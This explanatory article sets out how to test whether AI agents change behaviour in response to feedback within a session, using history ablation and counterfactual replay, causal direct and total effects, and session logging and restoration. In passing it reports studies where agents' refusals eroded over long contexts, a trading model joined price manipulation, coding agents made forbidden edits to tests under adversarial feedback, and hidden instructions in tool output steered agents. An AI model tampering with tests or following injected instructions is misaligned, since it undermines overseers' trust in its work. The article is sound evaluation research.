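# Testing whether an AI agent adapts to feedback within a session: history ablation and counterfactual replay

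## What in-session adaptation is and what can be mistaken for it

An AI agent is a language model that works through tools, such as a command line, a browser or a company's order system. The model chooses an action, a program carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses again. Over a long run, the agent's behavior often changes. For example, a coding agent may stop trying a command that has failed several times, or a customer-service agent may become stricter after its supervisor complains. Changes like these can look like responses to feedback even when they have other causes.

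In-session adaptation is a change in an agent's behaviour during a session that is caused by feedback from earlier in that session, while the model's weights (the numbers set during training) stay the same. Causation is difficult to establish because agents also change course for reasons unrelated to feedback. History ablation and counterfactual replay both test for it by returning the agent to a recorded moment, altering the information it had accumulated by then, and comparing what it does next.

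### How an agent with fixed weights can change

A deployed model's weights do not normally change while people use it. What changes is the input. At step *t* the model draws its action *a*ₜ from a probability distribution π that depends on the weights θ and on the context *C*ₜ, the text in front of the model at that moment:

*a*ₜ ~ π_θ( · | *C*ₜ)

*C*ₜ₊₁ = *C*ₜ ⊕ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ, *f*ₜ)

The sign ⊕ means "append", *o*ₜ is what the environment returned, and *f*ₜ is any evaluation of the action. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) writes the same loop with *o*ₜ and *f*ₜ merged, and notes that almost every agent framework implements it literally, by adding the action to the transcript word for word, followed by whatever came back. The weights θ stay fixed while the context changes at each step, so the fifteenth action comes from a different distribution than the first.

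*In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey by Run and Ding (2026), defines in-context reinforcement learning with the same fixed-weights condition. It also requires the context to contain evidence that the model can use to change later decisions in a direction relevant to the task. In-session adaptation replaces this second requirement with a weaker one: feedback must change later decisions, but the change can be useless or harmful.

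Context alone can have a large effect. In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026) gave a 9-billion-parameter model 109 tasks from four environments, including bug reports for one code repository and faulty queries for one database. With the weights frozen and earlier attempts replayed in the context, mean success rose from 28.8% to 49.4%. But they replayed the agent's actions, the environment's responses and the verdicts on each attempt together, so the result does not show how much of the gain came from the verdicts.

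A *session* is one continuous run in a single context window, the stretch of text a model can take in at once. *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, draws the same boundary and describes in-context change as lasting only until the session ends. A *decision point* is a recorded moment in the session when the agent had to choose its next action. The *history* at a decision point is everything in the context from earlier in the session: what the agent observed, what it did, and the feedback it received. *Feedback* is the part of the history that evaluates earlier actions, such as a reward, an error message, an approval or a criticism. The *task state* is the situation the agent faces at the decision point, including the files, the pending request and the results so far, but excluding any evaluation of its conduct. Feedback and task state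 sometimes overlap, as when an error message about a missing file both marks the last command as failed and reports a fact about the disk.

Some agents also write notes to an external store and read them back in later sessions. In *Learning on the Job* (2026), an agent with frozen weights and such a memory reached 2.6 times the single-trial success of a baseline that could only read from a static store. This is also learning from feedback, but it outlasts the session, so it falls outside the definition.

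### Who needs to know

Much of evaluators' work assumes that a system's behaviour stays the same. *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), a post from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes a government institute that tests "a fixed object" and treats the result as valid until the next release. The post is concerned with future models whose weights update during use, and treats retrieval and memory in the context as a separate matter. But behaviour can change even when the weights don't. Pacchiardi and colleagues count in-context change among the ways the assumption already fails, and point to safeguards that weaken over a conversation. The results of a test that starts from an empty context may therefore hold for an agent's first decision but no longer hold by its fifteenth.

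Operators have a different stake, because they may shape an agent unintentionally when they approve its actions one after another. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue and delivery pressure instead of preference. If an agent adapts to approvals, those given out of fatigue could make it more likely to take similar actions later in the session. The study does not show that agents do this, so an operator would have to test the agent in question. An operator who wrongly believes that corrections are working may also stop checking the agent's actions.

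### An example: twenty refund requests

In this invented example, an agent handles refunds for a shop. Twenty requests arrive in a fixed order, and for each one the agent can pay, refuse or ask the customer for a receipt. A supervisor comments after every request and objects whenever the agent has paid without seeing a receipt.

A tester records a session, then repeatedly samples the agent's next action from the context as it stood at two decision points. The agent asks for a receipt in 20% of samples at request 1 and 80% at request 15. By request 15, the context contains fourteen earlier requests, fourteen replies from the agent and fourteen comments, several of them complaints about receipts. At least four things other than the complaints could have caused the rise, although the complaints are the most natural explanation.

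The requests themselves may differ. The first customer may have wanted a $12 refund for a mug and given an order number, while the fifteenth wants a $900 refund for a laptop and gives no order number. An agent that had received no feedback from a supervisor might well treat them differently.

In *A Push Down the Mountain*, Margolin (2026) had a language model play a bank's silver trader, and a second bank asked it at six points in a long simulation to help move the price. Requests that emphasized feared losses won more cooperation than requests that emphasized gains, and this advantage shrank by 6.3 percentage points with each later request. Because every run presented the six requests in the same order, Margolin concludes that the decline could just as well come from later requests being harder to join as from the model growing wary over the session.

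**The agent's own earlier actions.** Language models tend to continue patterns in their context. If the agent happened to ask for a receipt at requests 4 and 6, its transcript then contains two examples of asking for receipts, and it may ask again regardless of what the supervisor said.

Gumaan measured this tendency in a setting where the feedback discouraged it. Six small models (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters) had just made a tool call that failed, and the transcript showed the error. Among four candidate next actions, the probability of choosing that call rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after it. Gumaan then replaced the error with an acknowledgement that didn't indicate success or failure, and found that the presence of the call's wording alone accounted for 83% of the effect.

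Larger models show related behaviour. Margolin rewrote the silver trader's past chat replies so that it appeared to have agreed with the other bank all along, but left its trades unchanged. The probability that the trader would go along with the bank was then 14.6 points higher. Choi, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *New Model, Old Habits*, switched models partway through a series of shopping tasks. A 27-billion-parameter model that inherited the history of a 4-billion-parameter one mentioned budgets and verification less often, nearly down to the smaller model's level. The strength of the effect varies, though. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, planted wrong answers in models' records of a long addition task. Models that answered directly, including some with over 200 billion parameters, then made more mistakes, while Qwen3 models that reasoned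 before answering did not.

**A longer context.** Request 15 comes at the end of a much longer text than request 1, and length can change behaviour even when the added text contains nothing about the agent's conduct. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) padded harmful requests with random tokens and measured how often agents refused. With 200,000 tokens of padding, GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate fell from about 80% to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only by half according to its main text. An agent that becomes more or less cautious over a long session may therefore be responding only to the length of the context.

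The kind of text matters as well as the amount. *CONTEXTECHO* (Ding, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared models placed at the end of real coding sessions with the same models placed after meaningless filler of equal length. For 17 of 23 models, the real session weakened the usual assistant manner by at least 0.30 points on a scale from 0 to 3, so length alone does not explain the effect. Shuffled sessions and unrelated sessions had a comparable effect, however, so it did not depend on the particular events of the session.

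**Chance.** A model samples its replies, and chance affects the refund case in two places. The first is the sampling at each decision point. With only five samples per request, 20% and 80% mean one reply in five and four replies in five. If we divided those ten replies at random into two groups of five, the groups would differ at least this much about one time in five. Taking more samples makes it easier to tell a real difference from chance.

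They do not remove the effect of chance on the recorded session itself. The fourteen replies before request 15 are one of many runs that could have happened, and an early chance difference can affect the rest of the session. When Margolin ran a second model through five simulations that differed only in the random seed, it went along with none of the requests in three of them, and with 50% and 83% in the other two. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents and found that two runs of the same agent on the same task often diverge within the first few percent of their text. Even when averaged over 500 tasks, scores for identical set-ups varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. Setting the temperature, which controls the randomness of sampling, to zero did not remove the variation. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026)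 reports that run-to-run noise made up about 54% of the variance in scores among genuine attempts at scientific prediction tasks.

### Why before and after is not enough

The rise from 20% at request 1 to 80% at request 15 doesn't distinguish between the explanations above, because all of them predict a rise. The same figures could come from a session in which the supervisor wrote nothing.

Collecting more data of the same kind helps only a little. Repeating the whole session many times in the same order averages out chance but does not rule out the other explanations. Shuffling the order of the requests from session to session also evens out the differences between customers. But the fifteenth request would still follow fourteen of the agent's own replies, in a longer context, so either of these could still explain a change in its behavior.

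A better control keeps the request and takes away the past. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, point out that a rising reward curve is reliable evidence of learning only when all the tasks are equally hard. They therefore score each task twice, once with the system's accumulated experience and once without it, and subtract:

*g*ₜ = *r*ₜ(with experience) − *r*ₜ(without experience)

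Whatever makes task *t* easy or hard for that system appears in both terms and cancels. In the refund case, this means giving the agent request 15 with an empty history. If it still asks for a receipt in 75% of samples, it does so almost entirely because the request involves a laptop, and hardly at all because of the supervisor's comments. If the rate drops to 20%, something in the history matters, but this test can't show whether it is the comments, the agent's own replies or the length of the text, because emptying the history removes all three.

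The remedy is to return to request 15, change only the comments, and sample again. The customer's message and the agent's fourteen replies stay the same, and so does the context length if the new comments are as long as the old ones.

| | Request 1 | Request 15 as recorded | Request 15 with the comments changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pending request | First customer's | Fifteenth customer's | Fifteenth customer's |
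| Agent's earlier replies | None | Fourteen | The same fourteen |
| Length of context | Short | Long | Equally long |
| Supervisor's comments | None | Fourteen | Fourteen, altered |
| Asks for a receipt | 20% | 80% | To be measured |

*Counterfactual replay* reruns a recorded decision point with one part of the record changed and the rest held fixed. *History ablation* reruns it with some or all of the history removed. Suppose the agent asks for a receipt in 80% of samples with the original comments and 30% with altered ones. The comments then account for the 50-point gap, provided it exceeds the noise floor, which is the difference between repeated replays of the unaltered history. If the rate stays near 80%, the recorded comments did not directly drive the choice at request 15. They may still have prompted the agent's first few demands for a receipt, which its later replies then copied.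 A replay that holds those replies fixed measures only the direct effect of the feedback, not the total effect.

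## Choosing which effect of the feedback to measure

A replay of request 15 that keeps the agent's earlier replies measures only the direct effect of the supervisor's comments. An operator may want the total effect, which also includes any effect the comments had by changing the replies to requests 2 through 14. The two can differ and need different experiments, so a tester has to choose between them first.

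### The paths from feedback to action

Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, uses the name *policy* for the distribution from which a model draws its next action. The policy depends on the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the full message history. The prompt and the tool descriptions usually stay constant during a session. For a test of feedback, the rest splits into three parts:

*a*ₜ ~ π( · | *s*ₜ, *ā*ₜ₋₁, *f̄*ₜ₋₁ )

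Here *s*ₜ is the task state, and *ā*ₜ₋₁ and *f̄*ₜ₋₁ list the agent's actions and the feedback it received before step *t*. The bar comes from medical statistics, where it marks a patient's treatment history. *Structural Nested Models and G-estimation* (2015) defines causal effects as comparisons between two treatment histories for the same group of subjects, and this definition also applies to two feedback histories.

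Feedback can influence *a*ₜ directly, because the model's probabilities depend on the comments in its context. It can also influence *a*ₜ through earlier actions, as when a complaint prompts the agent to demand a receipt and the agent later copies that demand. In a coding session, earlier actions also change the task state. An agent that runs the tests after a reprimand gets a test log, which becomes part of the task state for its next action.

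The agent's actions also affect the feedback it receives. The supervisor objects only when the agent has paid without seeing a receipt, so an agent that starts asking early gets fewer complaints. The sessions with the most complaints will tend to be those where the agent was most inclined to pay without a receipt, and it may still be inclined to do so at request 15. Complaints could then be correlated with fewer demands for receipts, even if each complaint makes a demand more likely. Adjusting for the agent's earlier replies does not solve the problem, because it also removes any effect that the complaints had through those replies.

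James Robins worked on this problem in medicine in the 1980s. For example, smoking causes emphysema, which in turn predicts both later smoking and death. Robins showed that in such cases the standard regression of the time could find an effect of an exposure that had none, whether or not the analyst adjusted for the intermediate condition (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014, *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*). Before his 1986 paper, epidemiologists discussed direct and indirect effects of exposures that vary over time without formally defining them. Robins defined these effects by what would happen under specified interventions.

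### Direct effect and total effect

Let *Y* be 1 if the agent asks for a receipt at request 15 and 0 if it doesn't. The *potential outcome* *Y*(*f̄*, *ā*, *s*) is the value *Y* would take if someone set the comments to *f̄*, the earlier replies to *ā* and the task state to *s*. The agent samples its replies, so *Y* varies even with all three set, and the comparison has to be between averages. Write *f̄* for the recorded comments and *f̄*′ for their substitutes. The direct effect is

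DE = E[*Y*(*f̄*, *ā*, *s*)] − E[*Y*(*f̄*′, *ā*, *s*)]

with *ā* and *s* as recorded in both terms. Statisticians call this a controlled direct effect. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) treats the cause and the intermediate variable as two factors that an experimenter can set, and defines the controlled direct effect as the average effect of the cause when the intermediate variable has a fixed value.

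The total effect leaves the earlier replies free to change. This creates a small complication: the supervisor's comments depend on what the agent does, so nobody can write the list of comments in advance. What a tester can set in advance is a rule for commenting. Under rule *g*, the supervisor objects whenever the agent pays without a receipt. Under rule *g*′, the supervisor sends a neutral acknowledgement every time. The agent writes all its replies afresh under each rule, and the total effect is

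TE = E[*Y*(*g*)] − E[*Y*(*g*′)]

Medical statistics uses the same construction, called a "dynamic regime", which specifies how to treat each patient as the results come in. Richardson and Rotnitzky give the example of HIV patients who all receive a drug at first, but continue taking it only if a blood count shows that they have not yet responded.

Which effect to measure depends on the decision it will inform. *Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013) gives the example of a drug that causes headaches. Patients take aspirin for the headaches, and the aspirin changes how well the drug works. The total effect shows whether the drug helps patients given their present aspirin habits. A doctor deciding whether patients should take aspirin during the treatment needs the drug's direct effect, both with and without aspirin. Similarly, an operator deciding whether the supervisor should keep commenting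 needs the total effect. An evaluator who wants to know whether, at request 15, the agent is still responding to the comments or only continuing a habit needs the direct effect.

A direct effect of zero does not rule out in-session adaptation, because the total effect may still be large. Mahale (2026) similarly notes in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that a single step in a run can have almost no direct effect on the outcome but a large total effect, because it changed what the agent chose to do at a later step.

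The total effect can also be zero when the direct effect is not. Mahale constructs a four-step chain in which one step retrieves a value of 0 or 1. A later tool call copies that value 90% of the time and inverts it otherwise, and the outcome is the average of the retrieved value and the tool call's output. In runs where the tool call inverts the value, changing the retrieved value moves the output by the same amount in the opposite direction. The total effect is then exactly zero if the random draws are kept the same, while the direct effect has a size of 0.25.

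The effects of feedback can offset each other in a similar way. Criticism for skipping tests may make a coding agent more inclined to run them at step 15. But if the same criticism already made it run them at step 12, it has less reason to do so again. Suppose the direct effect raises the probability of running tests at step 15 by 30 percentage points, and the effect through earlier actions lowers it by 25. The total effect is then 5 points, and the direct effect is 600% of it. It is therefore better to report both effects in percentage points than to report the direct effect as a share of the total.

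These definitions measure the effect of changing all fourteen comments together, but a tester can also measure the effect of a single comment. Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing When to Intervene*, define a "blip" as the effect that intervening at one decision has on a run's final outcome, given the history up to that point. Its size depends on what happens afterwards, so they define two versions, one in which later interventions continue at random and one in which there are none. A complaint after request 3 might have a large effect if no other complaint follows, and almost none if eleven do. They also warn that the effect of a whole policy of interventions is not generally the sum of its blips, so the effects of the fourteen comments measured one at a time may not add up to their combined effect.

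### The refund example in numbers

Suppose the tester measures how often the agent asks for a receipt at request 15. With the real comments in the context, it asks in 0.80 of samples. When neutral acknowledgements replace the comments and everything else stays as recorded, the rate is 0.50. When the same request is made in a fresh session, the rate is 0.40. When the tester reruns the whole session with the neutral acknowledgements in place of the comments, the rate at request 15 is 0.42.

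In the naive comparison, the rate at which the agent asks for a receipt rises by 0.60, from 0.20 at request 1 to 0.80 at request 15. The request itself accounts for 0.20 of this rise, because the agent asks the laptop customer for a receipt more often even with no history (0.40 against 0.20). The history other than the comments adds 0.10 (0.50 against 0.40), and the comments add the remaining 0.30 (0.80 against 0.50), so only half of the apparent response to feedback is a direct response to the comments.

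The rerun gives a total effect of 0.80 − 0.42 = 0.38. The direct effect is 0.30, so the other 0.08 comes through the agent's earlier actions. That 0.08 was included in the 0.10 for the remaining history, because that history contains the recorded replies, which the comments had helped to shape.

| What the agent has in front of it | Rate | Added by this step | Source of the addition |
|---|---|---|---|
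| Request 1, no history | 0.20 | | |
| Request 15, no history | 0.40 | 0.20 | The request |
| Request 15 after a session without comments | 0.42 | 0.02 | History that would have built up anyway |
| Request 15 with the recorded replies and neutral acknowledgements | 0.50 | 0.08 | Comments, through earlier actions |
| Request 15 as recorded | 0.80 | 0.30 | Comments, directly |

The rate of 0.42 is an average over many reruns, each with its own fourteen replies, so the 0.80 and the 0.50 should also be averages over many recorded sessions. If they come from a single session, the 0.08 includes the effect of anything unusual about the replies in that session.

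Pearl proves that a total effect always splits in this way, but the sizes of the direct and indirect effects can depend on whether the tester removes comments or adds them. The calculation above removes comments from sessions that had them. Adding comments to sessions without them might instead give a direct effect of 0.33 and an indirect effect of 0.05. The two calculations are certain to agree only if the effects are linear, meaning that each cause adds the same amount regardless of the other causes.

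In medicine, the measurement behind the 0.50 is usually impossible. It would require withholding a drug from patients while giving each of them the exact amount of aspirin they would have taken on the drug. As Pearl explains, this means observing the same people both with and without the drug. An agent's replies are saved, however, so the tester can put them in a new context with different comments.

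An average can also hide opposite effects. In *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) reversed the refund replay. They kept the user's messages from recorded conversations, replaced the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged", and had the model write its final answer again. The mean score rose by only 0.027 on a scale from 0 to 1. But on tasks with a pass-or-fail score, the change turned 51% of failures into successes and 15% of successes into failures. One of the five models, DeepSeek V3.2, scored 0.149 lower. In the refund case too, a direct effect of 0.30 could be an average of sessions where the comments mattered a great deal and sessions where they mattered little.

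Li and colleagues state that their effects hold for the user messages as recorded. Their replay doesn't account for what a real user might have written after a different reply. Anyone reporting a direct effect of feedback likewise needs to state that the effect holds for the recorded replies and task state.

### When a replay measures the direct effect

A replay never observes a potential outcome as such. It observes how often the model asks for a receipt when it reads an edited context. For that rate to equal the average potential outcome, this has to hold:

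E[*Y*(*f̄*′, *ā*, *s*)] = P( *Y* = 1 | *s*, *ā*, *f̄*′ )

The right-hand side is the agent's own probability of asking, which a tester can estimate by sampling many times. The equality depends on three conditions.

**The record must contain the full context.** If something outside the record influenced the agent, the replay puts the agent in a different situation. He, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *What Process Evaluation of Coding Agents Actually Measures*, list this as a condition for estimating the effect of a step from its recorded past. The condition fails under compaction, where the software around the agent drops or summarizes older text to save space. They found no compaction in any of their runs, in which coding agents searched for the files that a bug report concerned.

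When the record is complete, the next action varies only because of the model's sampling. He and colleagues assume that this sampling noise is independent of the task's difficulty and of everything that happened earlier. They then prove that the action chosen at each step is as good as randomized, given the recorded past. Epidemiologists rarely have this advantage, because a doctor may choose a treatment for reasons that no one wrote down.

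**The task state is restored.** Suppose the shop's order system now shows that the laptop customer has already received the $900. An agent that looks up the order during the replay then faces a different situation from the original request 15. *Replay Is a Family of Assertions* (2026) examined 121 forks, which are new branches started from a point in a recorded run. It found no structural mismatch in the 16,625 events that the forks shared with their originals, but stresses that a fork can copy the record correctly and still fail to reproduce the outside world.

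A one-step replay needs only the text that the model reads, because it stops before the agent's action takes effect. A continued replay also needs the files, databases and services behind that text. Testers can check that they have restored these correctly by rerunning recorded actions. He et al. reran 100 actions three times each and found the environment fully replayable. In *The Replay Gap* (2026), only one of 11,702 replayed actions returned a different code from the recorded one.

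**The feedback can change while the state stays the same.** Engineering cannot guarantee this condition, because it depends on what the edit means. Richardson and Rotnitzky note that a controlled direct effect makes sense only if the analyst can describe a well-defined intervention on the variable being fixed. *Direct and Indirect Effects of Sequential Treatments* (2012) applies the same requirement to other kinds of direct effect, saying that it must be clear how someone would carry out the intervention in practice. Here the intervention must replace the evaluation of the agent's conduct and leave every fact about the task unchanged.

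Sawarni and colleagues experiment on live sessions rather than replays, deciding at random whether to intervene at each eligible point in a run. Their method requires that intervening and not intervening each have some chance of occurring in every relevant situation. A replay doesn't require this because it can write the missing option into the context. Both approaches require that sessions not influence each other. An agent would break this requirement if it saved notes to a shared store during one replay and read them in the next.

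Even when all three conditions hold, the edited context may be one the agent would rarely encounter. For example, it could pair fourteen neutral acknowledgements with replies that the agent would almost never have written without complaints. In Mahale's chain, the recorded tool call is kept after the retrieval is changed, although the agent would then make that call only one time in ten. Mahale recommends reporting this probability next to the direct effect. If the model's provider supplies token probabilities, a tester can calculate a similar probability for the recorded replies under neutral comments.

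### Feedback that is also state

The supervisor's complaints come close to meeting the third condition. "You paid without a receipt again" is mostly criticism of the agent, and the transcript already shows that it paid. "You paid without a receipt, and our policy requires one above $50" also states a fact about the task. If the tester removes that comment, the agent loses both the policy and the criticism, so the measured effect combines the two.

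A compiler error is a harder case because it can combine a judgment of the agent's last edit with information about the code. A compiler translates source code into a runnable program. When it can't, it returns a message such as "Build failed: line 42 uses the name *total*, which does not exist." Here, "Build failed" is the judgment, and the rest is information about the code. *A Survey of Vibe Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) describes compiler feedback ranging from a bare report of success or failure to detailed reasons and locations.

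Each way of editing this message has a problem. If the tester replaces it with "Command finished", the agent gets no verdict, but it also no longer knows about line 42 and may reasonably move on to something else. Gumaan replaced a failed tool call's error with a neutral acknowledgement, which has the same drawback. If the tester deletes only "Build failed", the agent can infer the failure from the description. If the tester keeps only "Build failed", the agent still learns that the code does not compile, which is itself a fact about the code.

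For some tasks, the description may matter less than it seems to. In *Revisiting Feedback-Driven LLM Code Repair* (2026), the model repaired 94% of Java programs with compile-time errors when it saw the compiler's message, and 92% when it got "simple" feedback, which left out the compiler's details. Most of the errors were syntax errors, which a model can often find by reading the code. The comparison had no neutral condition, so we can't tell from it how much the verdict itself contributed. It also measured whether the repair worked, which can be the same even when the agents' next actions differ.

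When a message both criticizes the agent's edit and reports that the build failed, a tester can isolate the criticism by reporting the failure separately. Both versions of the context would include a status line with the compiler's description, followed by the criticism in one version and a neutral sentence in the other. The difference in the agent's behavior then measures the effect of the criticism, but not the effect of learning that the build failed. The tester can also replace the whole message and report the joint effect of the verdict and the information. This may be the effect an engineer cares about, but it does not separate adaptation to feedback from an ordinary response to a changed task.

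### Crossing feedback with state

The direct effect of 0.30 applies to the laptop request. To find out whether it also applies elsewhere, the tester can vary the feedback and the state together in a two-by-two design. The fourteen replies stay as recorded. The pending request is either the laptop or the mug from request 1, and the comments are either real or neutral. With invented figures for the mug, the results might look like this:

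| Pending request | Neutral acknowledgements | Real comments | Direct effect of the comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| $12 mug, order number given | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| $900 laptop, no order number | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.30 |

The effects of the comments in the two rows differ by 0.25. This difference is the interaction between feedback and state, and it would be zero if the two acted independently on this scale. An interaction like this would suggest that the agent applies the complaints mainly to large or poorly documented claims. Reporting only the 0.30 would overstate the comments' effect on small refunds, and reporting only the 0.05 could miss the adaptation.

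An interaction also makes the split of the original 0.60 rise depend on the order in which the tester makes the changes. The earlier calculation changed the request first and the comments last. If the tester starts with the mug and changes the request last, the history adds 0.10 (from 0.20 to 0.30), the comments add 0.05 and the request adds 0.45. The total is the same, but the comments now account for 0.05 of it instead of 0.30. Neither split is wrong. When feedback works only in combination with a certain kind of request, part of the effect comes from the combination, so a tester should publish the four rates along with any decomposition.

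Pearl describes an extreme case in which a patient takes aspirin only when on a drug, and the drug works only with aspirin. The drug has no direct effect if the tester holds aspirin at zero, the patient's level without the drug, but it does have one if the tester holds aspirin at a positive dose. Whether feedback has a direct effect can likewise depend on the state the tester holds fixed.

There is some evidence from real agents that the effect of feedback depends on the state in which the agent receives it. Sawarni and colleagues randomly gave coding agents either adversarial or neutral feedback after failed submissions. They estimated that adversarial feedback made forbidden edits to the tests more likely in particular states, including ones where the work was nearly finished but the tests contradicted each other. They measured the outcome of the whole run, so their estimate includes effects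 through later actions. *AgentSentry* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design for security. It crosses the user's request with the content of a tool's output at a restored decision point, to test whether instructions hidden in the output caused the agent's next action.

Some interactions come only from the limits of the probability scale. If the agent already asks for a receipt in 0.90 of samples under neutral comments, no feedback can raise the rate by more than 0.10. Odds, the probability of asking divided by the probability of not asking, do not have this ceiling. For the laptop, the feedback raises the odds from 1 to 4. The same fourfold increase would raise a rate of 0.90 to about 0.97, so an increase of 0.07 from that rate would equal the laptop's increase of 0.30 on the odds scale. For the mug, a fourfold increase in the odds would have raised the rate from 0.30 to about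 0.63, but the rate in the table is only 0.35, so that interaction appears on both scales.

Varying the state and the feedback independently is harder when the feedback describes the state. For the compiler, this would mean pairing code that does or doesn't compile with a message of success or failure, and the message would be false in two of the four combinations. An agent that rewrites working code after a false "Build failed" is responding to the message. If it leaves the code alone, it may have ignored the message, or it may have read the code and concluded that the message was wrong.

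## Recording a session and restoring a decision point

A replay can hold the past fixed only if the tester has saved the full text that the model received, the settings of the call and, for a continued replay, the environment that the agent's tools act on. These are much easier to save during the session than to reconstruct later.

### What to log

The basic record is the complete request sent to the model and the complete response at every step. A chat transcript leaves out much of this.

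| What to save | Why a replay needs it |
|---|---|
| System prompt and tool definitions | The model reads both, and operators revise them |
| Every message, in order and unedited | This is the history, including the feedback |
| Model identifier, provider and date | The provider may change the model behind a name |
| Temperature, reasoning effort and output limit | They affect which action the model chooses |
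| Hidden reasoning, even if encrypted | It can influence later actions and may mention the feedback |
| Memory files and retrieved documents, as they stood at that step | The agent may have copied feedback into them |
| Any deletion or summary made by the server | The model may have read a different text from the one in the log |

Canale and Soulis (2026) list each model's identifier, reasoning effort, output limit and dates of use in *ReplayRCA*, a benchmark that uses replay to score diagnoses of agents' failures. They warn that models served over the internet change with time, whereas a tester can pin an open-weight model because anyone can download its weights. The identifier alone may not show that a model has changed. One of their identifiers ends in "1017", apparently a release date, but "gpt-6-luna" has no date. They recorded and replayed all their agents' runs within one week of October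 2026, which left little time for a model to change.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a feature that removes the oldest tool results once a prompt passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens. Anthropic's servers remove them just before the model reads the prompt, which is easy to miss because the developer's copy still contains the full text. The response reports how many tool results the server removed, and a tester should save that report. A compiler error that arrived as a tool result at step 3 may be gone by step 15, and editing it in the log would then have no effect, although a supervisor's comment sent as an ordinary message would still be there.

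The threshold can also spoil a comparison if the substitute comments are shorter than the real ones. The shorter prompt may fall below the threshold, in which case the server deletes nothing from it and the two versions differ in their tool results as well as their comments. Anthropic offers a way to count a prompt's tokens before and after the deletion, so the tester can check both versions in advance.

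### Hidden reasoning

Many models reason before they act, and developers often can't read that reasoning in full. Anthropic returns an encrypted copy, which the developer must send back unchanged with the next request. OpenAI also returns encrypted reasoning by default. OpenAI's *Conversation state* tells developers who replay this reasoning to preserve the history that produced it.

According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, some models, including Claude Fable 5.2, check that each block of reasoning still follows the same system prompt, tools and earlier messages. A replay that edits the feedback fails this check. Anthropic's *Release notes* explain that a request fails if a developer edits an earlier message and then sends back reasoning from a later turn. OpenRouter, a service that forwards requests to many providers, describes a setting for the earlier Fable 5.1 that drops the affected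 reasoning and logs the change.

The tester should remove the agent's earlier reasoning from both the edited and the unaltered versions of the history. Removing it from only the edited version would create a new difference between the two. Keeping the reasoning in both is risky, even where the provider allows it, because it may mention the complaint that was edited out. For example, if the agent reasoned at request 9 that the supervisor wants receipts, the edited version would still reveal the complaint. A further replay of the unaltered history, with the reasoning intact, shows how much removing the reasoning changes the agent's behaviour.

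Canale and Soulis turned off reasoning in the agents they replayed, which avoids the difficulty. But an agent that adapts without reasoning may behave differently when reasoning is on.

### Restoring files, programs and remote services

If an agent only writes text, a tester can return to a decision point by cutting the transcript there. A coding agent also deletes files and installs packages, and editing the transcript does not undo those changes. The tester can restore the environment from a snapshot, which is a saved copy of it, or start from a clean environment and rerun the recorded actions in order up to the decision point.

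A snapshot has to include running programs as well as files. *DeltaBox* (Dong, Du and colleagues, 2026) points out that restoring the files alone leaves a running program with file contents in its memory that no longer exist on disk. Restoring the program alone leaves it working on files that have since changed.

Re-execution needs only the log and the starting environment, so it can work for sessions that nobody planned to replay, but it is slower than restoring a snapshot. When Dong and colleagues copied the files back, restarted the agent and repeated its earlier actions, one restoration took 14.2 seconds, about half of it spent on the repeated actions. Their system saves only what has changed since the last snapshot and restores a saved state in about 2 milliseconds. That speed matters for a search that backtracks constantly, but 14 seconds per restoration is acceptable for a test with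 fifty decision points. Re-execution also produces new observations that the tester can compare with the log.

Snapshots of the agent's machine do not cover remote services. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that updates a remote database and writes a local report about it. Restoring the machine removes the report but leaves the database updates in place. The paper's system therefore records a compensating action for each remote change, such as writing the old values back to the database, and runs these actions when it restores an earlier state.

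This only works when the service offers a way to undo the change. Nobody can unsend an email that a customer has read, so anyone testing the refund agent should use a simulated shop from the start. Planarian also gives the agent a description of the restored state and the results of earlier attempts. That information can help an agent recover from a mistake, but it would add new history to a replay, so a tester would have to leave it out.

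### Verifying the restoration: the ReplayRCA protocol

Canale and Soulis check the restored environment before they change anything. Their agents work in OpsWorld, a simulated back office for an online retailer, where they issue refunds, cancel orders and correct stock records. The tools are deterministic, so the same call in the same state always returns the same result.

To restore the state before step *t*, the software generates the starting state and compares its hash, a short fingerprint of the data, with the stored one. It then re-executes every recorded action from step 1 to step *t* − 1, and each observation must match the recorded one byte for byte. If both checks pass, the software replaces the agent's action *a*ₜ with a different action *a*′, proposed by the model whose diagnosis is under test. The agent sees the result and continues on its own, with the same model and settings.

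The software also replays the agent's own action from the same point, and the score is the difference in success rates:

score = (1/*k*) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*′) − (1/*k*) Σⱼ *Y*ⱼ(*t*, *a*ₜ)

Here *Y*ⱼ is 1 if continuation *j* completes the task and 0 otherwise, and *k* is 5. Canale and Soulis call the second term a "paired placebo", although its replays alter nothing. It is needed because an agent that failed once may succeed on a second try. In one failed run, replaying the agent's own action at step 42 led to success in three of five continuations. Without this baseline, a tester who edited the history at that step and saw three successes might have credited the edit.

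For a test of feedback, the restoration stays the same and the tester edits the comments instead of the action.

The byte-for-byte rule is stricter than the check in *The Replay Gap*, which compared only return codes. A return code shows whether a command reported success, but a command can print different text and still return the same code. In a real system, harmless differences in timestamps and process numbers would make a byte-for-byte comparison fail. The tester can hold the clock fixed or list in advance which fields may differ. Canale and Soulis expect their protocol to work with containers and databases, but they have demonstrated it only in OpsWorld.

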